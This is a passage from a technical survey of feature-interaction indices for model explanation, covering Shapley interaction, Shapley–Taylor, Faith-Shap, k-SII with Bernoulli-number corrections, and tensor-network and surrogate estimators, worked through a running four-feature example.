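| 1 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

SII, chaining and Shapley–Taylor each give the same score to rules that need two, three or four votes. The Banzhaf and Faith-Shap size masses rise towards the middle and then fall, so the scores from these two methods differ across the three rules.

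Part of the result holds for every set function. Let v̄(j) be the average of v over all sets of size j. Choosing a pair at random and then a context of size t at random gives an average joint effect of v̄(t+2) − 2v̄(t+1) + v̄(t). The same cancellation shows that the average SII over all pairs is

[v̄(n) − v̄(n−1) − v̄(1) + v̄(0)]/(n−1).

For F, this is (18 − 4 − 1 + 0)/3 = 13/3, which matches the average of one score of 6 and five scores of 4. Individual pairs' scores can still depend on mid-sized contexts, but their average depends only on inputs with at most one feature present or at most one absent.

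### Pair interactions by context size in neural networks

A single score does not show how a pair's joint effect changes with context size. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measure that change by reporting the mean joint effect separately for each context size. They call the context size the "order" of the interaction, although every group they score is a pair. The unweighted average of these means across context sizes is the SII.

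For each size, they take the absolute value of every pair's mean joint effect, average over pairs and inputs, and divide by the average across sizes. They applied this measure to image, text, point-cloud and tabular networks, including ResNet, BERT and several vision transformers. The curves were typically U-shaped, with strong interactions when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the features were present, and much weaker ones around half. The pattern had appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted until training ended.

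Deng and colleagues attribute the dip to training. A given pair has C(n−2,t) contexts of size t, a number that is largest when t is near (n−2)/2. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, averaging over more contexts weakens the signal. Assuming these gradients average to zero, they prove that the learning strength is proportional to (n−t−1)/√C(n−2,t). The predicted curve fits the measurements closely, but only after they replace n with a much smaller effective number of features.

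A simpler possible explanation is that the measure averages joint effects over contexts before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative effects therefore cancel, and there are more of them to cancel at middle sizes. Even if v were pure independent noise, the curve would be U-shaped. With twenty features, a pair has one context of size 0 and 48,620 of size 9, so the mean effect at size 9 would typically be about 220 times smaller than the single effect at size 0. The study shows that a pair's effects in mid-sized contexts largely average out, but not that the individual effects are weak. Taking absolute values before averaging would help separate the two explanations.

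The experiments that changed the networks are more informative. Deng and colleagues added terms to the training objective to encourage or suppress interactions in chosen ranges of context size, then compared the resulting networks. For two networks trained on census data, the table shows accuracy under adversarial attack, which makes small changes to the input intended to cause errors.

| Context sizes that training favoured | Five-layer network | Eight-layer network |
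|---|---|---|
| Small | 42.4% | 44.7% |
| No preference | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| Middle | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Large | 7.3% | 2.0% |

Networks that favoured large contexts also overfitted more. For the older image classifier AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test loss was 0.38 when the network favoured small contexts, 0.58 when it had no preference and 0.76 when it favoured large ones. An index can hide this link between context size and overfitting. Shapley–Taylor pair scores give little weight to the large contexts that dominate the most fragile networks, while chaining scores emphasise them.

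### Recovering the polynomial from a few points

The polynomial D_S(x) is enough to compute the score of S under any of these indices. Its degree is at most n − s, so its values at n − s + 1 different points determine it.

For features 1 and 2 in F, three points are enough. The polynomial equals 2 at x = 0, 5 at x = 1/2 and 14 at x = 1, and the only quadratic through these points is 2 + 12x². The three values are also the pair's Möbius, Banzhaf and co-Möbius scores. Simpson's rule, which integrates polynomials up to degree three exactly, turns them into the SII:

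(2 + 4·5 + 14)/6 = 6.

The same combination gives the SII of any pair among at most five features.

Evaluating the polynomial normally takes most of the computation. At x = 1/2, the extension is an average over all 2^n subsets, so the integral saves no computation unless v has a compact form. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) obtains a compact form by fitting a tensor network to the model. A tensor network replaces a table of 2^n numbers with small linked arrays, and its rank limits how much information passes between them. Each feature enters the network through a short vector, so making a feature partly present changes only that vector.

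The method, TN-SHAP, fits the network to a few hundred model outputs and then evaluates it at the required points. Scoring a group of size s takes 2^s(n−s+1) evaluations of the network, which is 76 for a pair among twenty features. The scores are exact for the fitted network, but the network may differ from the model. If the network's error is at most ε on every subset, the score of S is off by at most 2^s·ε, because each joint effect combines 2^s values and the size weights add up to 1.

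Heidari and colleagues compared TN-SHAP with KernelSHAP-IQ on a diabetes dataset. KernelSHAP-IQ estimates interactions by weighted regression on sampled subsets. The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores, where 1 means they are proportional.

| Group size | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 model evaluations | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
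| 1 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |

All the estimates for single features are good, and all those for triples are poor. TN-SHAP's main advantage is speed. Heidari and colleagues report that it is 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, excluding the time to fit the network. On the diabetes data, an explanation took 3 to 5 milliseconds after fitting, compared with 88 to 738 for KernelSHAP-IQ. Including the fitting time, divided among 100 nearby inputs, raises TN-SHAP's time to about 70 milliseconds per explanation, which makes it only about 1.3 to 10 times faster.

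Larger groups also need a more flexible network. In a test on a synthetic function, a network of rank 3 explained 96% of the variance in scores for single features but only 74% for triples. At rank 5, both figures were at least 99%.

Anyone implementing TN-SHAP should check which polynomial the code evaluates, because the weights depend on it. In D_S(x), the coefficient of x^t is a sum of Möbius coefficients, which the SII multiplies by 1/(t+1). In a rescaled version of D_S(x), the coefficient of x^t is a sum of joint effects over contexts of size t, which needs the weight p(s,t). The derivation in the paper includes the rescaling, but the printed pseudocode omits it and still applies p(s,t). For feature 1 in F, the pseudocode would give 3.42 instead of 5.

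*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) adapts the method to molecules and other graphs by linking the arrays in the same pattern as the graph. On molecules of up to twenty atoms from the Mutagenicity dataset, the cosine similarity to exact scores was 0.993 for single atoms and 0.969 for pairs. To reach a similarity of 0.95, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer model evaluations than sampling methods. The choice of training subsets mattered more for triples, where adding subsets that differ by a few connected atoms raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.91.

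Fewer model evaluations did not always save time. Heidari and Rabusseau also timed their method, TN-SHAP-G, against GraphSHAP-IQ, Muschalik and colleagues' exact method for graph networks. For one explanation of each molecule, TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds and GraphSHAP-IQ took 12. TN-SHAP-G was faster for most molecules only after 50 repeated queries, when it took 301 seconds and GraphSHAP-IQ took 579. In a faster setup with about 4 seconds of training, TN-SHAP-G was ahead after more than five queries. The comparison counts the full running time of GraphSHAP-IQ for every repeat, although one set of stored Möbius coefficients would be enough to compute every index in the table above.

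### Converting the coefficients of a surrogate

ProxySHAP, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, uses the Möbius shares. It runs the model on a sample of subsets, fits a simpler surrogate to the outputs and converts the surrogate's coefficients into scores. The simplest surrogate is a linear regression on products of presence variables. Its fitted coefficients are its Möbius coefficients, so each score is a sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by its share.

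The main version uses boosted decision trees. An input reaches a leaf of a tree if certain features are present and certain others are absent. Suppose a leaf adds c to the output and requires a features to be present and b to be absent. If S lies within these a + b features and has u members among the b that must be absent, the leaf contributes

c · (−1)^u · ∫₀¹ x^(a−s+u) (1−x)^(b−u) dG_s(x)

to the score of S. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The paper writes this as a sum over Möbius shares, but the sum collapses to the same integral that gives the size weights.

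For example, a leaf that adds 6 when features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent has the extension 6·x1x3(1−x2). Differentiating with respect to x1 and x2 leaves −6x3. The leaf therefore contributes −6 · 1/2 = −3 to the SII of features 1 and 2.

Scoring a group takes one pass through the trees. The earlier method ProxySPEX converts trees through Fourier coefficients, and in the worst case the computation it needs quadruples with each extra level of depth.

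Errors in the surrogate carry over to its scores. Because the indices are linear, the correction needed is the score of the difference between v and the surrogate, which ProxySHAP can estimate from the model outputs already collected. This correction makes the method exact once the sample includes every subset, but it adds noise. For groups of k ≥ 2 features, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled subsets. With 100 features, the bound for triples is 100 times the bound for pairs, ignoring constants.

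Tests on 32 tabular datasets showed the same trend. The correction helped single-feature scores and, with enough samples, pair scores in small and medium-sized problems. For larger groups it often increased the error. The paper recommends using it mainly with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than n^(k−1).

Across 54 tabular, image, text and graph datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. In a test on 200 image–caption pairs with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than either competing method. With the correction, it took about ten times as long and the explanations did not improve. Many of the models explained in the tabular tests were boosted trees, which could favour a tree surrogate,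 but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on transformers and graph networks.

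## Bernoulli corrections that make the orders add up

Interaction scores can be normalised within a group or across groups. Normalising within a group S means that the size weights on all its contexts sum to 1, so the score is an average of the group's joint effects. Normalising across groups means that the scores of all groups up to explanation order k sum to v(all features) − v(no features), a property called efficiency. *SHAP-IQ* defines the two properties separately and points out that the SII has the first but not the second.

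### Why the SII adds up to too much

The product of n binary features equals 1 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. A pair has a joint effect of 1 only when the other n − 2 features are all present, and the SII gives that context a weight of 1/(n−1). Each pair therefore scores 1/(n−1), which is a weighted average of its joint effects. But there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so their scores add up to n/2. This total is 2 for four features and 10 for twenty, although the output is 1 in both cases.

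Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example to argue that the excess has no simple correction, because it depends on how many features the product contains. A model can contain products of several sizes, so dividing all its pair scores by one constant would not help.

The excess arises because the SII counts the same effect in many subsets. In a group R of r features, each subset of size s receives 1/(r−s+1) of the Möbius coefficient m(R), and there are C(r,s) such subsets. For a group of four, the shares add up to 1 over single features, 2 over pairs, 2 over triples and 1 for the group itself. The single features already account for the whole effect, so every further order adds to the excess. In F, the SII scores total 18 for single features, 26 for pairs, 24 for triples and 12 for all four features. Together they add up to 80, while the output is 18.

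When joint effects differ in sign, the total can be negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues added up the SII scores of all groups in a majority vote, where the full group's output is always 1. They found that the total changes sign and grows in magnitude without limit as voters join, going from −1 with three voters to 7 with five and −33 with seven.

### SHAP interaction values

For explanations that stop at pairs, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each of its two members. Each pair's score is then added to the total once, and half of it is subtracted twice, so the pair scores cancel and the total is the sum of the original Shapley values.

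Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced this repair as part of SHAP interaction values. These values form a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. The cells off the diagonal contain the interactions, and the cells on the diagonal contain what remains of each feature's Shapley value, called its main effect:

Φ_ij = ½ · SII({i,j}) for i ≠ j,

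Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ_{j≠i} Φ_ij.

For F, the matrix is:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Feature 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Feature 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Each row sums to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to 18. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) adds one more cell for v(no features), so the total is the model's output.

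The factor of ½ can cause confusion because the published formula includes it in the size weight, as t!(n−2−t)!/(2(n−1)!). The average is the same as the SII's, and the ½ splits each pair's score between its two cells in the matrix, one in each member's row. Features 1 and 2 have an SII of 6, which appears as two 3s. Anyone comparing a cell with an SII score from other software has to double the cell's value first. Dhamdhere and colleagues write the main effect as φ_i − ½ΣΦ_ij because their Φ_ij is the full pair score. Applying that formula to cells that are already halved would subtract only half the correct amount.

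Lundberg and colleagues compute the matrix exactly for tree models. Following the recursive axiom, they run their algorithm for Shapley values twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once with it absent, and subtract the results. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to reach similar precision for the Shapley values on a kidney disease dataset, and more than three years for the interactions.

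The repair works well when no more than two features interact at once. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a "sickness score" in which fever and cough add 2 each, and having both adds another 6. For a patient with both symptoms, compared with a healthy person, the Shapley values are 5 and 5. The repaired scores are 2 for fever, 2 for cough and 6 for the pair, matching the rule. In the same paper's study, 33 people divided the credit among the symptoms, and their consensus agreed with the Shapley values. They could assign credit only to single symptoms, so the study does not test whether people find the repaired scores natural.

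### Negative main effects

The diagonal of the matrix for F is harder to accept because all four main effects are −2, even though every feature adds at least 1 in every context.

Dhamdhere and colleagues raise the same objection using x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs that score c/2 each, so its main effect is 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. A larger bonus for having all three features thus lowers the main effect of each one, which becomes negative when c exceeds 6. (Their paper gives the main effect as 1 − c/3, which puts the change of sign at 3.)

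We can find the cause by adding up all the pair scores that involve feature i. Let M_t be the mean marginal contribution of i over contexts of size t. Averaged over every other feature j and every context of size t, the joint effect of i and j is M_{t+1} − M_t. The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the average over all pairs, so the scores of the n − 1 pairs add up to M_{n−1} − M_0. The main effect is therefore

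Φ_ii = φ_i − ½(M_{n−1} − M_0).

Here M_{n−1} is what the feature adds when it joins last and M_0 is what it adds when it joins first. For feature 1 in F, this gives 5 − ½(15 − 1) = −2.

The main effect is still a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weights that add up to 1. But the weight on the largest context falls from 1/n to 1/n − 1/2, which is negative for three or more features. With twenty features, it is −0.45, while the weight on the empty context is 0.55. A feature's main effect therefore falls as its contribution to the full input rises. This violates the monotonicity axioms, which rule out negative weights and which the SII satisfies.

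### Deriving the general correction

To report groups of up to k features, we can keep the SII for groups of size k and correct the score of each smaller group using the larger groups that contain it. Let c_j be the multiplier for groups with j extra features. The corrected score of S is then

Φ_S = Σ_{j=0}^{k−s} c_j · Σ_K SII(S ∪ K),

where K runs over all sets of j features outside S. Setting c_0 = 1 keeps the group's own SII.

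Now add up the corrected scores of all nonempty groups of up to k features, and count how often the SII of a particular group U appears. U contributes to the score of each of its nonempty subsets. It has C(u,j) subsets that leave out j of its members, and each of them uses the multiplier c_j. In the grand total, SII(U) is therefore multiplied by

Σ_{j=0}^{u−1} C(u,j) · c_j.

For single features, this is c_0 = 1, and the Shapley values already add up to the required total. The multiplier for every larger group must therefore be zero:

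Σ_{j<u} C(u,j) · c_j = 0 for u ≥ 2.

Each value of u determines one more multiplier:

- u = 2: 1 + 2c_1 = 0, so c_1 = −1/2.
- u = 3: 1 − 3/2 + 3c_2 = 0, so c_2 = 1/6.
- u = 4: 1 − 2 + 1 + 4c_3 = 0, so c_3 = 0.
- u = 5: 1 − 5/2 + 5/3 + 0 + 5c_4 = 0, so c_4 = −1/30.

These are the Bernoulli numbers B_0, B_1, B_2 and so on, already known from formulas for sums of powers. Every odd-indexed Bernoulli number after B_1 is zero.

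Deriving this sequence requires both efficiency and the assumption that c_j is the same for groups of every size. Without that assumption, efficiency allows other corrections as early as k = 3. For example, we could remove a triple's excess by subtracting a third of its score from each of its three pairs and leaving the single features alone. In F, the single features would then stay at −2, the pair {1,2} would score 2, the other pairs 0 and the triples 6, which also add up to 18. The Bernoulli numbers give a simple end point, which this alternative lacks.

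### From Shapley values to Möbius coefficients

Bordt and von Luxburg published the general correction under the name n-Shapley values. More recent papers such as *TT-FSI* (2026) call it k-SII. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists it among the efficient variants of the SII and notes that the shapiq library implements it for any model.

Bordt and von Luxburg define the scores recursively, starting from the Shapley values at k = 1:

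- if s = k, then Φ_S^k = SII(S);
- if s < k, then Φ_S^k = Φ_S^(k−1) + B_{k−s} · Σ_K SII(S ∪ K), where K runs over all sets of k − s features outside S.

Each time k increases by one, the recursion adds the SII scores for the next group size and uses them to adjust the scores of all smaller groups. Expanding the recursion gives the sum derived above, with c_j = B_j. At k = 2, the scores are the SHAP interaction values, with the two matrix cells for each pair added together.

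When k reaches n, the scores are the Möbius coefficients. To prove this, consider a group R that contains S and q other features. A group S ∪ K inside R, where K has j members, receives 1/(q−j+1) of m(R) under the SII. There are C(q,j) such groups, so the total share of m(R) that reaches S is

Σ_{j=0}^{q} C(q,j) · B_j/(q−j+1) = [1/(q+1)] · Σ_{j=0}^{q} C(q+1,j) · B_j.

The sum on the right, with u = q + 1, is the one we set to zero to make the scores efficient. It is zero whenever R is larger than S. When R = S, the share is 1, so the score for S is its own coefficient, with nothing added from any other group. Grabisch and colleagues had already derived this result as a formula for converting SII scores back into Möbius coefficients.

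The same argument partly covers smaller values of k. If R has at most k members, all the terms in its sum are available, so m(R) goes entirely to R. Only the coefficients of groups larger than k spread to other groups. A k-SII score is therefore the group's own Möbius coefficient plus some share of these larger groups' coefficients, which are not reported separately. If the larger groups' coefficients are all zero, the scores are exactly the Möbius coefficients.

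Bordt and von Luxburg tested the simplest case, k = 1, on a model that had no feature interactions and predicted whether people had long commutes. For the feature they plotted, the estimated Shapley values lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned for that feature.

### The four explanations of F

F has four features, so it has four k-SII explanations.

| Explanation order k | Feature 1 or 2 | Feature 3 or 4 | Pair {1,2} | Each other pair | Each triple | All four | Total |
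|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | – | – | – | – | 18 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 6 | 4 | – | – | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 6 | – | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

Feature 1's score starts at its Shapley value of 5. At k = 2, we subtract half the sum of its three pair scores, 14/2 = 7, which gives −2. At k = 3, we add a sixth of the sum of its three triple scores, 18/6 = 3, which gives 1. The score stays at 1 at k = 4 because B_3 is zero.

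The pair {1,2} goes through the same corrections one step later. Its score starts at 6. Subtracting half of its two triples' total of 12 lowers the score to 0, and adding a sixth of the full group's 12 raises it to 2.

Each row of the table is also enough to recover the original Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, for any k, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares when each group's score is divided equally among its members. For feature 1 at k = 3, the single-feature score is 1, half the sum of its pair scores is −2 and a third of the sum of its triple scores is 6, which add up to 5. They use this in a bar chart that shows how much of each feature's Shapley value comes from each interaction order, but generally not which features interact.

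### Reading an explanation at a single order

Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 15, but the second row of the table alone could suggest to a reader that each feature of F lowers the output and only the pairs raise it. Features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of at least 2 in every context, and no pair in F ever has a negative joint effect. A reader of the third row might still conclude that features 1 and 2 do not interact and that the other pairs are redundant. The misleading signs in both rows come from the correction for the bonus of 12, because neither row has a term for a four-way effect.

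The swings grow with the size of the unreported effect. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, tabulate how k-SII divides the coefficient of a group of r features. At k = 2, each pair receives 1/(r−1) of it and each single feature receives −(r−2)/(2r). For a group of four, the single-feature share is −1/4, which is why the bonus of 12 lowers each feature of F from 1 to −2. In larger groups, the share approaches −1/2. (Bordt and von Luxburg also give a general formula for the shares, but the printed version has the wrong binomial coefficient and would give feature 1 a score of 2 at k = 2.)

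A product of twenty features whose output is 1 gives these totals:

| Explanation order k | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | −9 | 10 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 22.7 | −85 | 63.3 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 200 | −506.7 | 285 | 1 |

Adding triples to this explanation makes it worse than using pairs alone, and adding groups of four makes it worse again. The scores settle only when k gets close to 20. This case is extreme, but smaller groups produce the same pattern. If a model's output depended only on a product of six features, like the six-carbon effect in the benzene ring, the totals at k = 3 would be 0.5 for single features, −4.5 for pairs and 5 for triples.

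If the scores change from one order to the next, the model must contain interactions above the lower order, but unchanged scores don't rule them out. In a majority vote among three players, each player scores 1/3 at k = 1. At k = 2, each player still scores 1/3 and every pair scores 0, so the vote looks like a simple sum. At k = 3, the players score 0, the pairs score 1 each and the triple scores −2. The pairs scored 0 at k = 2 because their joint effects cancelled in the SII.

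A correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are right. *SHAP-IQ* proves that its sampling method keeps the estimated k-SII scores efficient, meaning that they add up to the correct total. Suppose that, with twenty features and k = 3, every triple's estimated SII is too high by 0.1. Each feature belongs to 171 triples, so its score would be too high by 171 · 0.1/6 = 2.85. Each pair's score would be too low by 0.9, and the feature, pair and triple errors would cancel in the total.

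How large k needs to be depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measure this with the average size of the groups in a model's decomposition, weighted by the absolute values of their coefficients. For F, the average is (4·1 + 2·2 + 12·4)/18, or about 3.1. The average varied widely across the four types of classifier they compared on four datasets. Their nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high averages but tended to be less accurate than models with no interactions, so a model can need a high explanation order even if its interactions don't make it more accurate.

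Enouen and Liu propose a test for k = 1 that avoids computing interactions. They train an additive model, which has no interactions, on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, they consider the Shapley values generally trustworthy, and if it is less accurate, they advise caution. The test extends to higher orders by letting the additive model include interactions among up to k features.

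Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a low-order explanation, but passing it is weaker evidence in the explanation's favor. Two models can agree on real inputs and still differ on the inputs with replaced features that v also uses. An additive model passes the test perfectly, even though the conditional average can give it interactions when its features are correlated. When there are few enough features, computing the scores at k = n avoids these problems, because nothing is left over to spread to smaller groups.

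## Indices that fix the explanation order in advance

The Bernoulli corrections start from scores that don't depend on the explanation order k, then adjust them to sum to the correct total. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap include k in their definitions, so their scores are efficient without correction. Like k-SII, both reduce to the Shapley value at k = 1. For larger k, the three usually disagree, because the axioms that determine the Shapley value no longer determine a unique index.

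### Why four axioms are not enough

Linearity lets us work with one unanimity game u_R at a time. Let R have r members. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to every group that is not inside R. Symmetry gives all groups of size s inside R the same score, q_s. Efficiency then requires

r·q_1 + C(r,2)·q_2 + ... + C(r,k)·q_k = 1.

At k = 1, only the first term remains, so q_1 = 1/r, which is the Shapley value's equal split. At k = 2, the equation has two unknowns, and any value of q_1 works if q_2 makes up the difference. For example, if we set q_2 to zero for every R, the index consists of the Shapley values and a score of zero for every pair. This index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency but contains no information about interactions.

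With four features, these axioms leave three free numbers at k = 2 (one each for r = 2, 3 and 4) and five at k = 3. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *SVARM-IQ* that an efficient interaction index is unique only under further conditions.

It is reasonable to require an explanation to be exact when it can be. If v has no interactions above order k, its Möbius coefficients already form an efficient explanation, so the index should return them. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all do this. The three indices therefore differ only in how they divide the coefficients of groups larger than k.

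In F at k = 2, the only such coefficient is the bonus of 12. If each single feature receives y from it and each pair receives z, efficiency requires

4y + 6z = 12.

Shapley–Taylor sets y = 0 and z = 2, k-SII sets y = −3 and z = 4, and Faith-Shap sets y = −2.4 and z = 3.6. The choice of y needs a justification for each index.

### The interaction-distribution axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom, interaction distribution. Under this axiom, S gets zero from u_R if S has fewer than k members and R contains S and at least one other feature. The score of a group below the top order therefore measures only that group's own interaction and includes nothing from larger groups.

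This determines the score of every group in every unanimity game:

- If R has fewer than k members, every smaller group inside it gets zero, so efficiency gives R itself the whole 1.
- If R has k or more members, every group of fewer than k features gets zero. The C(r,k) groups of size k inside R must share the 1, and symmetry makes their shares equal, so each gets 1/C(r,k).

By linearity, the Shapley–Taylor score of a group S is

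- m(S) if s < k;
- Σ_{R⊇S} m(R)/C(r,k) if s = k.

For F at k = 2, each of the six pairs gets 12/6 = 2 from the bonus. The pair {1,2} scores 2 + 2 = 4, the other five pairs score 2 each and the four single features score 1 each, for a total of 4 + 10 + 4 = 18. At k = 3, the four triples get 3 each, the pair {1,2} scores only its own coefficient of 2 and the other pairs score 0.

A group's score therefore stops changing once k exceeds its size. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order scores still mix interactions of different sizes. Raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

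### The top-order weights from orderings

The index can also be defined by putting all n features in random order and measuring the joint effect of a group S of size k in the context of the features that come before every member of S.

To find the weight on a context T of size t, count the orderings in which exactly T comes before the first member of S. The members of T fill the first t places in t! ways. One of the k members of S comes next, and the remaining n − t − 1 features follow in any order. The chance of this is

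t! · k · (n−t−1)!/n! = (k/n) · 1/C(n−1,t).

For a pair in F, a context of size 0, 1 or 2 has weight 1/2, 1/6 or 1/6 respectively, compared with 1/3, 1/6 or 1/3 under the SII. The pair {1,2} scores 2/2 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 14/6 = 4, as before.

Efficiency holds within each ordering, as it does for the Shapley value. In a unanimity game u_R where R has at least k members, a group S of size k has a joint effect of 1 only if the rest of R has already arrived. Only the last k members of R to arrive meet this condition, so each ordering gives the whole 1 to that group. Averaging over orderings produces the equal split.

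### The same weights from a Taylor series

The name of the index comes from a second derivation. Give every feature the same probability x of being present, and let h(x) be the expected output. This is the multilinear extension with all its arguments equal to x, so h(0) = v(no features) and h(1) = v(all features). Taylor's theorem gives

h(1) − h(0) = Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} h^(j)(0)/j! + ∫₀¹ [(1−x)^(k−1)/(k−1)!] · h^(k)(x) dx,

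where h^(j) is the j-th derivative of h.

The extension is linear in each feature's probability, so differentiating twice with respect to the same feature gives zero. The j-th derivative therefore contains only terms for j different features. Each set of j features appears j! times, once for each order of differentiation, so

h^(j)(x)/j! = Σ_{|S|=j} D_S(x),

where D_S(x) is the expected joint effect of S when each outside feature is present with probability x. At x = 0, D_S(x) is m(S), so the Taylor terms below order k are sums of Möbius coefficients. The remainder becomes a sum over groups of size k, in which each group contributes

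∫₀¹ k(1−x)^(k−1) · D_S(x) dx.

When we expand D_S(x) over contexts, the weight on a context of size t becomes k·∫₀¹ x^t (1−x)^(n−t−1) dx. This is a beta integral equal to k·t!(n−t−1)!/n!, the same weight we found by counting orderings.

For F, h(x) = 4x + 2x² + 12x⁴. At k = 2, the total for single features is the first-order term, h′(0) = 4. The total for pairs is the remainder, ∫₀¹ (1−x)(4 + 144x²) dx = 2 + 12 = 14.

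Taylor's theorem doesn't require us to expand around the baseline, so the Taylor analogy does not by itself justify measuring lower-order effects there. Expanding around the full input at k = 2 gives features 1 and 2 a score of 15 each, features 3 and 4 a score of 13 each, the pair {1,2} a score of −8 and every other pair −6. These scores also add up to 18. Each single-feature score is now the loss from removing that feature, and the pair scores correct for counting shared losses more than once. This version fails the exactness condition, because it would give the function x1x2 a score of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair.

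### Faith-Shap as a regression

Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley values. Among all additive approximations of v that are exact for the empty and full sets, the Shapley values give the one with the smallest weighted squared error. KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, relies on this fact. *Faith-Shap* replaces the additive approximation with a polynomial of degree k, whose coefficients are the scores Φ_L of all groups of up to k features. The scores minimise

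Σ_A μ(A) · [v(A) − Σ_{L⊆A, l≤k} Φ_L]²,

where A runs over all subsets of the features. The inner sum adds up the scores of every group inside A, so it is the explanation's prediction of v(A).

For a subset of a features, with a between 1 and n − 1, the coalition weight is

μ(A) = (n−1)/(C(n,a) · a · (n−a)).

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the prediction must be exact for both. For the full set, the inner sum contains every score, so an exact prediction is the same as efficiency.

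The coalition weights are not size weights. A coalition weight multiplies a squared error in one value of v, while a size weight multiplies a joint effect in one context. With four features and k = 2, the two sets of weights are:

| Number of features in the subset or context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition weight on the squared error in v(A) | ∞ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | ∞ |
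| Size weight on a pair's joint effect | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | – |

We can solve the regression for F by hand. The polynomial fits the first five terms of F exactly, which leaves the bonus. By symmetry, every single feature gets the same amount y and every pair gets the same amount z, and efficiency gives z = 2 − 2y/3. The bonus is zero for every subset except the full set, so any other prediction is an error:

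- y for one feature;
- 2y + z = 4y/3 + 2 for two features;
- 3y + 3z = y + 6 for three features.

With four subsets of size 1, six of size 2 and four of size 3, the weighted squared error is

y² + (3/4)(4y/3 + 2)² + (y + 6)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives 20y/3 + 16 = 0, so y = −2.4 and z = 3.6. Each single feature in F therefore scores 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, the pair {1,2} scores 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, and every other pair scores 3.6. The total is −5.6 + 5.6 + 18 = 18.

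The single-feature scores are negative because the pair scores have to account for a four-way effect. Pair scores large enough to reach 18 on the full input add up to too much on inputs with three features, and negative single-feature scores reduce that error.

### The uniqueness theorem and its formulas

The uniqueness theorem applies to indices that come from a regression of this form with positive, finite weights on every subset except the empty and full sets. For any given k, exactly one of these indices satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, and it is the one with the weights above.

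The regression satisfies linearity whatever its weights are. It satisfies symmetry exactly when each subset's weight depends only on the subset's size, and efficiency exactly when the empty and full sets have infinite weight. The dummy axiom restricts the weights of the other subsets. *Faith-Shap* shows that, when all the weights are finite, linearity, symmetry and dummy together leave only two free parameters in the weights.

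Over the range of parameters that the paper recommends, the weight of A in this family is the chance of drawing exactly A when a probability x is drawn from a beta distribution and each feature is then included independently with probability x. The Faith-Shap weights are a limiting case, in which the density is proportional to 1/(x(1−x)). Its integral diverges at both ends, which produces the infinite weights on the empty and full sets. For the other subsets, the integral of x^(a−1)(1−x)^(n−a−1) is (a−1)!(n−a−1)!/(n−1)!, which is proportional to μ(A). If x is always 1/2, every subset has the same weight, and the resulting index, which *Faith-Shap* calls Faith-Banzhaf, is not efficient.

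In terms of Möbius coefficients, the Faith-Shap score of S is

Φ_S = m(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k+s)] · C(k,s) · Σ_R [C(r−1,k)/C(r+k−1,k+s)] · m(R),

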